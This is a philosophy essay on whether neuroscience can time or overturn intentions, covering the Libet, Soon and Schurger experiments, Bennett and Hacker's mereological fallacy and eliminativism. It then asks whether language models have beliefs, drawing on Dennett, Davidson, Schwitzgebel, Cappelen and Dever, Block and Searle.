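In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) made the best-known attempt to time an intention. Five students watched a spot of light that circled a dial every 2.56 seconds. They waited for one full turn and then, whenever they felt like it, flicked the fingers or wrist of the right hand. Afterwards they said where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm registered when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that precedes such movements.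 Because the recording of a single movement is too noisy, the researchers averaged the recordings over series of 40 movements.

When subjects said they had planned none of the movements in a series, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before muscle activity began. The subjects reported that the wish to move came only about 200 milliseconds before that activity. To check their timing, the researchers also gave them weak pulses on the hand at random moments. Subjects reported these about 50 milliseconds too early on average, so the wish may have come about 150 milliseconds before the movement. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to act.

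Haggard and Libet set out the reasoning that made this result famous. If the conscious intention came first, it could start the neural preparation, but if it came second, it must be a consequence of brain activity "rather than the cause of it". The last step is a mistake, because an event can be both a consequence and a cause, like a domino that is knocked over and then knocks over the next one. Libet thought that a person had time to veto the movement after becoming aware of the wish to move.

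### Predicting a choice

Libet's subjects chose only when to move. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which people also chose what to do. Subjects lay in a brain scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with either the left or the right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. By their reports, they made the decision within a second of the press in about nine trials out of ten.

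The researchers trained a pattern-recognition program on the scans of 12 people to tell left choices from right ones. The program predicted the choice better than chance seven seconds before the decision, using activity in a region at the front of the brain and another in the parietal cortex. The scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind neural activity, so the researchers estimated the true lead at up to ten seconds.

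Soon and colleagues plot accuracies of between 50 and 60 per cent for these regions before the decision, while guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The early activity therefore carries some information about the choice, but this is compatible with a slight leaning towards one button that the person could still go against. John-Dylan Haynes, who led the research, said in a press release that the team did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse what these regions have prepared.

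### Noise that reaches a threshold

Libet took the start of the readiness potential to be the start of a process aimed at moving. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered another explanation. They suppose that a movement begins when a fluctuating level of activity, *u*, reaches a threshold. In each short interval *dt*, the level changes by

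du = (I − ku)dt + cξ√dt

Here *I* is a weak, constant input that comes from having agreed to move at some point, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, and *cξ* is random noise. Without the noise, *u* would settle at *I/k*, just below the threshold, but the noise makes it fluctuate until it crosses the threshold by chance.

On this account, the slow build-up results largely from how researchers average their recordings. They line the recordings up at the moment of movement, so every recording they use ends with a threshold crossing. Similarly, if someone filmed the sea and averaged only the seconds before a wave wetted a certain rock, the water would appear to climb steadily towards the rock, though nothing was steering it there.

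Schurger and colleagues fitted the model's parameters to how long people waited before moving, and found that the same values reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They also tested a new prediction. While subjects were waiting to move, a click sometimes signalled them to press at once. If activity constantly rises and falls, the fastest responses should come when it is already near the threshold. As predicted, the voltage before the click was more negative in the fastest third of responses than in the slowest third, although subjects could not have known that a click was coming. On this model, the brain commits to moving only when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. People report the wish to move at roughly that time, so most of Libet's gap disappears.

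### How the evidence stands

*What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) reviews four decades of this research. Later experiments have generally confirmed that the readiness potential begins before the time people report. The reported time is much less certain. A 2018 study that repeated nearly all of Libet's experiment put it about 100 milliseconds later than he had. A meta-analysis of almost 40 experiments found that the reported time also depends on whether the instructions say "urge" or "intention". In another method, subjects hear a tone at random moments and cancel the movement if they are already thinking of making it. This method dates the intention to about 1.4 seconds before the movement, though still after the readiness potential begins. Triggiani and colleagues conclude that the time of conscious intention is "still elusive".

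In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) played a tone at random times. When subjects heard it, they had to hold still and then say whether they had been preparing to move. The readiness potential before the tone did not differ detectably between those who said yes and those who said no. It appeared clearly only when the tone came too late for them to stop. Gavenas and colleagues tested several models, and only a version of Schurger's reproduced this pattern, but they acknowledge that other researchers think rival models explain much of the earlier evidence equally well. Few of the experiments now support Libet's assumption that the readiness potential begins with an unconscious decision, but no replacement is generally accepted.

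### What Libet's subjects intended

Libet's subjects could describe what they timed as a "wanting", an "urge", an "intention" or a "decision", but these are different things. A man on a diet may have an urge to eat a cake and intend not to. Triggiani and colleagues, including the philosopher Alfred Mele, think that an intention settles what someone will do, while a want leaves it open. On this view, Libet may have timed an urge rather than an intention.

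According to *The performance of mind*, the subjects had also consciously decided to move before any readiness potential began. They had agreed to flick their wrists and were only waiting for a moment to do it. If Anscombe had asked a subject why she was flicking her wrist, the subject could have answered that she was taking part in an experiment. Asked why she did it just then, she could have said "No particular reason". Neither answer mentions an event just before the flick. Three of the five subjects told Libet that a few of their movements had come without any prior urge, and he still counted those movements as voluntary.

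Defenders of brain-based accounts can look for the standing intention instead. In one study that Triggiani and colleagues describe, paralysed patients saw on a screen which movement to attempt and then chose when to attempt it. Activity in the parietal cortex began when the instruction appeared. But the researchers could connect this activity with an intention only because they knew what the patients had been told to do and what the patients then tried to do. Duff made the same point about pain and the scanner.

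### Whether a brain can decide

The press release on Soon's study, distributed by the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, describes one interpretation of Libet's work, that "it is the brain that makes the decision, not a person's conscious mind". Practical Ethics' *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (2008) asks who "we" are in the claim that we choose freely. The word might refer to our conscious selves, to the whole mind, or to body, brain and mind together.

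In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett objected to talk of brains that decide. They call such talk the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part". According to the thesis *Wittgenstein, Criteria and the Ineffability of Consciousness*, they argue that behavioural criteria govern the use of psychological predicates, and that only a whole living creature can satisfy these criteria. A person with toothache groans and holds her jaw, but a brain can do neither. They conclude that it makes no sense to apply such predicates to brains. Bennett and Hacker rely on section 281 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein says that only of a living human being, and what behaves like one, can we say that it sees or is conscious. In their view, "My brain decided to press the left button" is neither true nor false, because nobody has given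 it a meaning.

Bennett and Hacker allow metaphors, analogies and technical uses with their own rules. Schurger's "neural decision to move now" is a technical use, since he defines it as the crossing of a threshold. But a neural decision in this sense is not something a person makes after weighing what to do, so "The brain decided before she did" does not describe two decisions of the same kind.

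In *Sculpting the space of actions*, Keestra (2014) doubts that philosophers can fix the rules for using psychological words in advance. Bennett and Hacker compare conceptual truths to a system of measurement and empirical findings to the measurements scientists make with it. They find the rules in what competent speakers say, and illustrate them with words such as "vixen". Keestra replies that competent speakers disagree about whether animals and patients in a vegetative state are conscious, so not every psychological word has settled rules. This is less of a problem with "decides", which people ordinarily apply to persons without hesitation.

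Daniel Dennett and John Searle replied in *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007). Dennett agreed that it would be a mistake to attribute fully fledged beliefs to a part of the brain, but he thought it useful and harmless to attribute something like beliefs to it. A small child, for example, may "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor before she knows what doctors do. In Dennett's view, scientists can explain an intelligent person by parts that do simpler jobs, and those parts by still simpler ones, until they reach parts that plainly need no intelligence. He held that it is up to scientists to find out whether this approach helps, and that a philosopher cannot rule it out by consulting his own sense of English.

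Bennett and Hacker answered that the child does some of what a person with the belief does, whereas a piece of brain does none of it. This difference does not show that Dennett's extension is harmful. Immunologists say that certain cells "recognise" a virus and "remember" it for years. They have tests for both, and nobody is misled. The words would mislead if someone inferred that the cells have recollections, much as people infer from the brain's "decision" that the person did not decide.

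Searle objected that Bennett and Hacker confuse the grounds for attributing a mental state with the state itself. He held that we learn from a woman's groans that she is in pain, but the pain is an event in her brain. Bennett and Hacker answered that criteria such as groaning partly determine what "pain" means, so they are more than evidence for something else. They also denied that thinking takes place in the brain. If a woman has a thought while in the library, she thinks it in the library, although the neural activity that makes this possible is in her skull.

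Their answer counts against the idea that a brain itself feels pain or thinks, but it doesn't show that mental states are not brain states. A person is sunburnt because her skin is, and a brain-based theorist can likewise say that she intends to leave because her brain is in a certain state. The person is still the one who has the intention. The fallacy doesn't affect Soon's result either, because we can say without committing it that activity in a person's brain gives some indication of which button she will press before she is aware of choosing.

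### Eliminativism

Paul Churchland drew a more radical conclusion from neuroscience. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, and that a better theory may replace it. It has laws, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. It also refers to states that nobody can see, and people use it to predict what others will do. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and other people explained fits by demons. Later scientists concluded that phlogiston and demons did not exist, rather than discovering what they really were.

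Churchland thought everyday psychology had a poor record. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, learning or how someone catches a ball while running. It has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, and it fits badly with the sciences that study the body. Functionalists should take this seriously, because if beliefs are whatever plays the role that Lewis's theory T gives them, and T is badly wrong, then nobody has beliefs.

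The objection that Churchland must at least believe his own theory assumes that beliefs exist, which is what he disputes. He compared it with an argument that someone might once have given for vital spirits, that anyone who denies they exist must have none and so must be dead. That argument likewise assumes that life requires vital spirits.

Defenders of the grammatical view reply that mental predicates are not theoretical terms. Avowals are not theories about the speaker, and people also use these words to confess, make promises and ask for reasons. Nobody introduced "remember" to explain how memory works, so the word is not defective for leaving that unexplained. They add that no discovery about neurons could refute the claim that Maria got up from dinner to look for her coat.

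This reply is right that people use these words for much more than theorizing, but a word with many uses can still depend on a false assumption. People used "witch" to accuse and condemn, for example, although there were no witches. Defenders of the grammatical view must therefore also show that attributing beliefs and reasons assumes nothing about inner workings that neuroscience could refute. If Davidson was right that reasons are causes, attributing a reason does make such an assumption.

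Churchland's case is weak for another reason. Tom's cousin could predict Tom's visit, but no theory in neuroscience comes close to doing this without mentioning what Tom wants. Churchland showed that we could in principle find out that nobody has beliefs, but he gave little reason to expect it.

### Thought without a matching process

Brain-based accounts assume that each thought or intention has a corresponding neural process. Wittgenstein questioned this in sections 608 to 610 of *Zettel*, a collection of remarks that Anscombe and von Wright published in 1967. He assumes that when he speaks or writes, a system of impulses goes out from his brain and corresponds to his words, but he asks why that system should continue further towards the centre. He suggests that the order in what he says might arise out of something that has no such order.

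He compares this with two kinds of plant that produce identical seeds. Each seed grows into the kind of plant it came from, but nobody could predict which kind without knowing the seed's history. In the same way, he suggests, when I recognise a man and remember his name, nothing need have been stored in my nervous system in the meantime. He says that if this upsets our idea of causality, it is time someone upset it.

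These remarks contain two ideas. The more modest is that no neural process need match a thought part by part. The thought that the last train leaves at 11.40 has parts, such as a train and a time, but the brain activity that enables Maria to have it need not divide up in the same way. This is quite plausible, and it does not mean that she could think without a brain. Even this idea counts against expecting to read a sentence-like belief off a brain scan.

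Wittgenstein's bolder idea is that two people could remember different names without any difference in their bodies. He offers no evidence for this, and biologists have since found the kind of difference between seeds that his example imagined to be missing. Soon's results also suggest that there is some neural difference between choosing left and choosing right, although 60 per cent accuracy is far from reading a thought. Wittgenstein could reply that he was asking why we think scientists *must* find such differences, not predicting what they would find. Finding differences in particular cases does not show that scientists must find them in every case.

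### Malcolm's argument from mechanism

In "The Conceivability of Mechanism" (1968), Norman Malcolm, an American pupil of Wittgenstein, imagined a complete neuroscientific theory that states, for every movement of a human body, earlier neural conditions sufficient to produce it. When a man climbs a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof, we say that he climbs because he wants his hat. The theory explains the movements of his legs by states of his nerves and muscles, without mentioning wants. Malcolm argued that if those states were enough to move his legs, his legs would have moved in the same way whether or not he wanted the hat, so it would not be true that he climbed because he wanted it.

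A natural objection is that the man's want depends on his neural states, as the temperature of a gas depends on the motion of its molecules. Physicists can explain what a gas does by its temperature or by its molecules. Malcolm replied that the laws about gases are discoveries, which we can derive from discoveries about molecules. But someone who wants his hat, and thinks he must climb to get it, will climb if nothing prevents him and he has no stronger aim. He argued that this is part of what "want" means and not a discovery, so no fact about nerves could explain why it holds.

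However, the meaning of "want" does not make it true that *this* man wants his hat, and that fact may well depend on his brain. If so, had he not wanted the hat, his brain would have been in a different state and his legs would have stayed on the ground. The fact that the neural conditions were sufficient for his movement therefore does not show that his want made no difference.

Others object that the two explanations answer different questions. The neural theory explains why the man's legs followed exactly that path, while his reason explains why he climbed, and would explain it equally well if he had started with the other foot. Wittgenstein drew a similar contrast between the pupil's calculation and the movements of her pen. Malcolm answered that the man cannot climb unless his legs move, so if his wants have no influence on the movements, they have none on the climbing either. He was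 right that the contrast is not enough on its own, because the two explanations can both be true only if what the man wants makes a difference to how his legs move.

This creates a difficulty for anyone who accepts the bolder idea in *Zettel*. If the man could want different things while his brain stayed the same, they can no longer object that his legs would have moved differently if he had wanted something else, and a complete neural explanation really would leave no role for his wants in causing the climb. Wittgenstein could avoid this conclusion by denying that there will ever be a complete neural explanation. Someone who expects neuroscientists to find one, and still wants to say that the man climbed because he wanted his hat, has to accept that the man's wants depend on his brain.

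## Attributing mental states by interpreting behaviour

A person's wants may depend on their brain, but nobody needs to examine it to find out what the person wants. Defenders of the grammatical view explain this by the meaning of words such as "want". Daniel Dennett, Donald Davidson and Eric Schwitzgebel also hold that we can attribute beliefs and desires without a theory of inner workings, but they argue from the way these states make sense of what people do. Such arguments extend to machines more easily than the grammatical one does, and several philosophers now apply them to language models.

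### The intentional stance

Dennett often used the example of a chess computer. Someone who wants to predict its next move could calculate what the currents in its circuits will do, which Dennett called taking the physical stance. She could also take the design stance, which means reading the program and working out what it will do in the current position, assuming that the machine works as it should. Neither method is feasible against a strong program. Chess players instead treat the computer as an opponent that knows the rules, sees the board and wants to win. If a bishop attacks its queen, they expect it to save the queen, because a sensible player would.

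Dennett called this method of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. We work out what a system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. We then expect it to do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires. To exclude trivial cases, he required that we learn something from the method that we did not already know. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to, but we can make the same prediction without mentioning wants.

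Dennett argued that beliefs are more than a convenience for people who cannot predict behaviour from physics, because they pick out real patterns in behaviour. He imagined a Martian who can predict everything from the motions of particles. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to buy some wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian needs an enormous calculation to make the same prediction, and cannot understand how the eavesdropper managed without one. He has missed the pattern that would have held whichever road the husband took and wherever he bought the wine. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows someone to describe the facts more briefly than by listing them one by one, even if the description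 contains some errors.

Such a pattern need not match anything in the machine part by part. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board. But no line of the program stated such a rule, and the tendency came from how its other rules worked together. Fodor thought that a belief had to be a distinct inner structure. Dennett, as Shevlin reports in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, called this view "industrial strength Realism" and did not adopt it. His own view implies that a chess computer has beliefs, which he was willing to accept.

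### Radical interpretation

Davidson's version begins with an interpreter who has to understand a speaker without knowing his language or beliefs in advance. What the speaker says depends on both what his words mean and what he believes, and the interpreter cannot observe either separately. If Kurt says "Es regnet" whenever it is raining near him, she may guess that the words mean that it is raining. Her guess assumes that Kurt usually notices the weather. If his beliefs about it were wildly false, the same words could mean almost anything.

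Davidson's solution was that the interpreter must assume from the start that Kurt's beliefs are mostly true and reasonably consistent, and look for the meanings that fit. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Under this principle, a speaker can still be mistaken. If a friend points at a ketch and calls it a yawl (both have two masts), he may use the word differently or may have misjudged the position of the smaller mast, and we decide by which explanation better fits the rest of what he says. But Davidson thought that an interpreter who gave up charity altogether could not tell what a speaker believed, and so could not find him wrong about anything. He concluded that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what someone believes.

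On this view, having one belief requires having many others. Nobody could believe that the last train leaves at 11.40, for example, without many other beliefs about trains and times. Davidson was also much less liberal than Dennett about what can have beliefs. He argued that only a creature that can interpret the speech of others has them, which excludes the chess computer.

Davidson assumed that an interpreter can tell which sentences a speaker *holds true*. An interpreter who understands a language model's English may still be unable to tell this, because the model will write "The last train leaves at 11.40" in a short story as readily as in a reply to a traveller. A novelist does the same, but we can find out what she thinks by watching her catch a train. With a system that only produces text, an interpreter has to find some consistent difference within the text between what the model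 asserts and what it writes on request.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that whether someone believes something depends only on facts near the surface. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted on seeing them and to think less of a friend who buys a pair. These dispositions hold only if nothing interferes. A believer may keep quiet in front of a proud owner, or wear the dungarees to put off an unwelcome suitor. Nobody could list all the dispositions, but ordinary speakers easily recognise new ones. Schwitzgebel compares believing something to being an extravert. Something in an extravert's brain explains why she seeks company, but being an extravert consists in the pattern of what she does and feels.

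Ryle had already called belief a disposition, but his account faced the problem that what a belief leads someone to do depends on her other beliefs and desires. Schwitzgebel avoids this by including dispositions to form further mental states, and he uses Lewis's method to remove the resulting circularity. Functionalists use the same method, but Schwitzgebel leaves out the finer details of the mind's inner workings. Even without them, his test still excludes the timer that happened to switch the heating on whenever the flat was cold, because it would do nothing in an unexpected frost.

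He supports the view by asking why we care what people believe. Suppose Trina and Jordan both find plaid dungarees hideous, and they act, feel and reason alike, but Jordan's inner workings are quite unlike Trina's. If "believes" applied only to Trina, we would need another word for what they have in common, and we would use that word for nearly every purpose, particularly with new acquaintances whose inner workings we know nothing about. This is a good argument about the everyday word, though psychologists may still want a narrower term for a state that only human beings have.

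Because his list includes feelings, Schwitzgebel thinks that a system without any conscious experience could be at best a borderline believer. For AI systems he therefore introduces "belief*", which requires only the outward part of the pattern. A language model believes* something if it

- consistently says so when someone asks, and often when the matter is relevant to another question;
- rarely denies it or professes ignorance;
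- usually draws the obvious conclusions from it;
- does not change its answer without new evidence.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element stands two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, giving iron's atomic number as 27, then listed iron as 26 and ended with the correct answer, cobalt. Schwitzgebel concluded that the models of the time probably had no belief* about such matters, although they came close enough on widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The same test would apply to later models, which may well pass it.

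He expects people to stop qualifying their statements about what robots think. If someone moves the pills while a nursing robot is out of the room, and the robot goes back to the old drawer, the staff will say that it thinks the pills are still there. People will come to see the question of whether it *really* thinks so as a philosopher's quibble.

### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, object to starting with any account of what belief is. A biologist who wants to study frogs finds some and looks at them, without first needing a theory of what makes something a frog. We can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her, even though linguists still disagree about what a language is. Cappelen and Dever approach language models in the same way, without first settling what belief is.

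Their first premise consists of plain observations. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it correctly. It also makes suggestions, tells jokes and corrects its mistakes.

The second premise links these capacities to others. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about that topic, and anything that knows something believes it. Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and therefore goals. Anything that chooses its actions and answers to suit its goals can reason. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT has the full set of capacities, which they call "the whole hog", including beliefs, desires and plans that it acts on.

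Cappelen and Dever argue that anyone who accepts that Claude answered a question about Spain has reason to accept that it knows something about Spain. In their view, we constantly infer knowledge from correct answers, for instance when we set examinations, and if we refuse to do so here, we can't explain why Claude's answers keep coming out right. They claim only that each step in this reasoning is reasonable unless something counts against it, not that it holds in every possible case.

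This is why they deny being functionalists. They treat conversation as evidence of belief and take no view on what belief consists in, which is what functionalism tries to explain. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't refute that conclusion. In their view, imagining a mindless machine that talks as we do likewise shows only that the evidence could mislead us. They think a critic who wants to overturn the conclusion that language models have minds must name something that minds require and show that language models lack it.

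Attributing mental states by interpreting behaviour depends on reliable observations. Cappelen and Dever argue that people detect minds correctly well over 99 per cent of the time. People rarely mistake a refrigerator for something they can talk to, for example. Even ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, deceived few people for long. A company vice-president who took it for a colleague became exasperated after four replies. But people achieved this record in a world where nearly everything that could hold a conversation was a person. They may be good at recognising people and animals but worse at judging a machine trained on human writing. Cappelen and Dever reply that audiences readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction, but this only shows that people are willing to attribute minds, not that they would do so accurately.

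They also have to show that people mean these descriptions literally. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry with her will take it back if a friend asks whether refrigerators can be angry, but someone who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and describe the route. Loose descriptions can also be qualified, as when we say "roughly an hour" instead of "an hour", but "Claude roughly answered my question" can only mean that the answer was not quite to the point. We can also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered our question, which would be odd if the verb were literal for one and loose for the other.

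Users also don't seem to be pretending when they treat "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as Claude's answer. They don't get tired of treating it that way or decide to treat it as a question about films, whereas children who use leaves as teacups get tired of the game and can decide at any moment that a leaf is now a plate.

These tests show that people are sincere, but not that "told" and "answered" imply a mind. "Maria and the timetable both told me that the last train leaves at 11.40" is a normal sentence. If we asked a traveller whether the timetable really told him that, he would say yes and point to the column. We speak this way about things that nobody thinks have beliefs. If ChatGPT answers questions only in the sense that a timetable does, the first premise is true, but we cannot infer from its answering that it knows.

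Cappelen and Dever can reply that ChatGPT, unlike a timetable, can be corrected in conversation. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and a user replies that Gareth Evans did, it acknowledges the mistake and changes its answer. This is a better reason for attributing understanding than the way people talk. But one such exchange is weak evidence, because a system that accepted every objection, including wrong ones, would respond in the same way.

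### More cautious versions

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) also start from everyday practice but claim less for it. They hold that if a conversational partner seems to have a mind, it is reasonable to treat it as having one until there is reason not to. They also treat widespread talk about what models believe as some evidence of what "belief" means. Botanists seeking a scientific definition of "plant" took ordinary usage as a rough guide. They excluded kelp but had reason to prefer a definition that covered green plants in general to one that left most of them out. Similarly, a theory of belief that excludes language models has to explain why so many speakers are mistaken.

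Grzankowski and colleagues call their view modest inflationism, and they limit it to states for which there is a plausible and undemanding account, such as belief, desire and knowledge. They are much more wary of attributing consciousness or moral agency. If an undemanding account turned out to be false of human belief, it would be unclear why it matters that a model satisfies it. They answer that the account could still describe a simpler state that is genuinely mental, but a sceptic will ask what makes that state mental. One of the accounts they offer comes from Fodor, for whom a belief is an inner state with a certain content and certain effects. If he is right, conversation can provide evidence that a model has beliefs, but only its inner workings can make that true.

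They also discuss how behaviour itself can count against an attribution. A tutor who thinks that her student understands arithmetic will change her mind if he does no better than chance on other teachers' tests. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some language models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people make similar mistakes. Many say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's Ark. One such slip shows little about either a person or a model, so we need to look at how each responds across a range of cases.

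Shevlin, a co-author of the paper, explains in a separate article why belief is a better candidate than pain for attribution based on behaviour. He calls a concept *deep* if it restricts how a state comes about, and *shallow* if it does not. English verbs differ in the same way. "Fly" is shallow, because we say that aeroplanes fly although they do not flap their wings, but "swim" is deeper, because we do not say that submarines swim. "Nausea" is deep because it is tied to particular bodily processes, whereas we attribute beliefs from long-term patterns in what someone says and does.

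He also suggests that belief is a matter of degree along several dimensions. A state can be more or less responsive to evidence, available for reasoning about other things, and charged with feeling. People with Capgras delusion, for example, insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often have no account of who did it or why. The philosopher Andy Egan places such delusions halfway between belief and imagination. A chess computer's states bear only on chess, while a language model's cover almost every subject that people write about, and the model can combine them. This difference answers the complaint that anyone who attributes beliefs to language models must put them on a level with chess computers. It does not settle how much of the pattern is enough, which Schwitzgebel thinks depends on what we want the attribution for.

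Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* tests language models against existing theories, the method that Cappelen and Dever reject. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but they doubt that this is enough for belief. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. On this view, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. To have beliefs, a model therefore needs goals as well as correct answers, and its outputs must be stable enough for those goals to explain them. If it advised a user to save and then, because the user had reworded the question, to spend, neither goal would explain its advice.

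Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive, and leave the question open. Their doubt applies to Cappelen and Dever's inference from answering questions to having goals, because a single answer is compatible with too many goals to show which one a model has. AI agents provide an interpreter with more evidence, since she can observe whether hundreds of commands serve the same end and whether the agent returns to that end after a setback.

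### What prediction leaves out

For Dennett, attributing beliefs is above all a way of predicting and explaining behaviour. Defenders of the grammatical view agree that it serves this purpose. For example, Maria's friend can predict that she will leave dinner at 11.15 because he knows when she thinks her train goes. But defenders of the grammatical view deny that prediction and explanation are the only uses of mental predicates, or the ones that give them their meaning.

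When Maria says to a friend "I believe the last train leaves at 11.40", she is, as Moore's paradox suggests, telling him when the train leaves, not taking the intentional stance towards herself. If he relies on her and misses it, he can complain that she told him the wrong time. If she says "I intend to wait for you at the station" and then goes home, he can ask her to explain herself. Anscombe's shopper, who comes home with cheese instead of butter, has likewise made a mistake in what he did, and crossing out "butter" on his list would not correct it. By contrast, if a chess computer leaves its queen undefended, its opponent has no complaint and just changes his opinion of how it plays.

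An interpretationist can answer that this is one more pattern. People usually try to do what they say they will do, partly because others will hold them to it, and this makes them easier to predict. That explains why Maria's word is good evidence of what she will do, but not why her friend may complain that she let him down even if he knew she was unreliable and correctly predicted that she would go home.

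Cappelen and Dever are closer to the grammatical view, since they begin with ordinary descriptions and count assertion among the things ChatGPT can do. They even allow that someone who accepts McDowell's account of perception may say that we directly perceive that a model has understood us. But their argument requires only that conversation be good evidence of belief, and it does not consider what speakers are answerable for when they assert something. The user who corrected ChatGPT about *The Varieties of Reference* may get McDowell's name again in a new conversation the next day. As Shevlin notes, much of what a model picks up from its users lasts only for a single conversation or stays within one user's account. Someone who only wants to predict the model can attribute a belief that lasts until the conversation ends, but someone who wants to hold it to what it said yesterday needs a speaker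 who is still there to answer for it.

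## Whether inner workings can overturn an attribution

People usually have only behaviour to go on when they attribute beliefs by interpretation, but researchers can also examine a language model's weights and activations. Cappelen and Dever discuss a puzzle about a race between four people that ends with exactly one tie, between two of them. Claude correctly answers that 36 results are possible. (There are six ways to choose the pair who tie, and six orders in which that pair and the other two runners can finish.) They conclude that Claude reasoned its way to the answer, unless something counts against this, and they accept that a system could also answer correctly from memory. If an engineer traced the computation and found that the model had stored this question and its answer, we would still say that it gave the right answer, but not that it had worked it out.

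This supports claim (b), that facts about inner workings can overturn an attribution. It is harder to say which facts can overturn one, and whether they do so because reasoning or believing consists in certain inner workings, as claim (c) implies.

### The lookup machine and the Chinese Room

In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up stored replies (the argument is set out in Grzankowski 2024, *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*). There are only finitely many sensible conversations of a limited length, and Block supposes that programmers have written them all out and stored them. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the next line. It could talk about any subject and pass the Turing Test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a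 person by their typed answers. Block thought it would have no intelligence of its own, since it only plays back what its programmers wrote.

In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with instructions in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the instructions, matching the symbols by shape, and passes out sensible answers in Chinese. From outside, the room seems to contain someone who knows the language. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding what they mean.

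A well-known reply is that the man is only part of the system that answers the questions, so the system might understand Chinese even though he does not, just as Maria has beliefs even though no piece of her brain has any. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. But this man would not duck if someone shouted "Look out!" in Chinese, and he could not order a meal from a Chinese menu. Knowing a language involves much more than producing replies in it, so the story shows that the right replies are not enough for understanding, but it does not show that the right behaviour as a whole is not enough.

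Block's machine is a harder case, because its table could in principle be extended to cover movements too. An interpretationist must then either accept that the machine has beliefs or add a requirement about how it produces its behaviour. Cappelen and Dever think philosophers should ignore such stories, because people's reactions to a strange imaginary case count for very little compared with billions of real conversations with ChatGPT. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about ChatGPT from the Chinese Room. But Block needed only one possible case of the right behaviour without intelligence, and no number of conversations with a different machine could show his case is impossible.

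A rough calculation shows how different a language model is from Block's machine. Suppose that a user has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, which is surely far too few. The table then needs 1,000 replies for the first turn, 1,000² for the second and 1,000ⁿ for the *n*th. For the tenth turn it needs

1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ replies.

Grzankowski mentions an outside estimate that GPT-4 has about 1.7 trillion parameters, which are mostly its weights. That makes about 6 × 10¹⁷ replies for each parameter. Even if every parameter could hold a complete reply, the model would run out of space at the fifth turn. With only 100 things to say at each turn, the tenth turn would still need 10²⁰ replies, or about 60 million for each parameter.

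A language model must therefore produce most of its replies by some method that also works for conversations nobody has stored, although it may have memorised the answers to particular questions, such as well-known puzzles. The calculation does not show that this method amounts to reasoning, because a simple trick can also take up much less space than a table. The calculation also does not affect Block's argument, which requires only that his machine be possible, whatever its size.

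### Predicting the next word

Critics often say that language models only predict the next word. This is partly right, because at each step a model outputs a probability for every word, or part of a word, that might come next. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has called such models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Cappelen and Dever reply that the facts about prediction do not show that predicting words is all the models do. Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is a piece of dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

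They also consider a stronger version, on which next-word prediction fully explains everything a language model does. They reply that if understanding questions is one of the things it does, the critic has admitted that it understands, and if not, he has assumed what he set out to prove. This reply is too quick, because the critic can describe what needs explaining neutrally, as the text that appears on the screen. He can then argue that prediction explains this text without any need to mention understanding.

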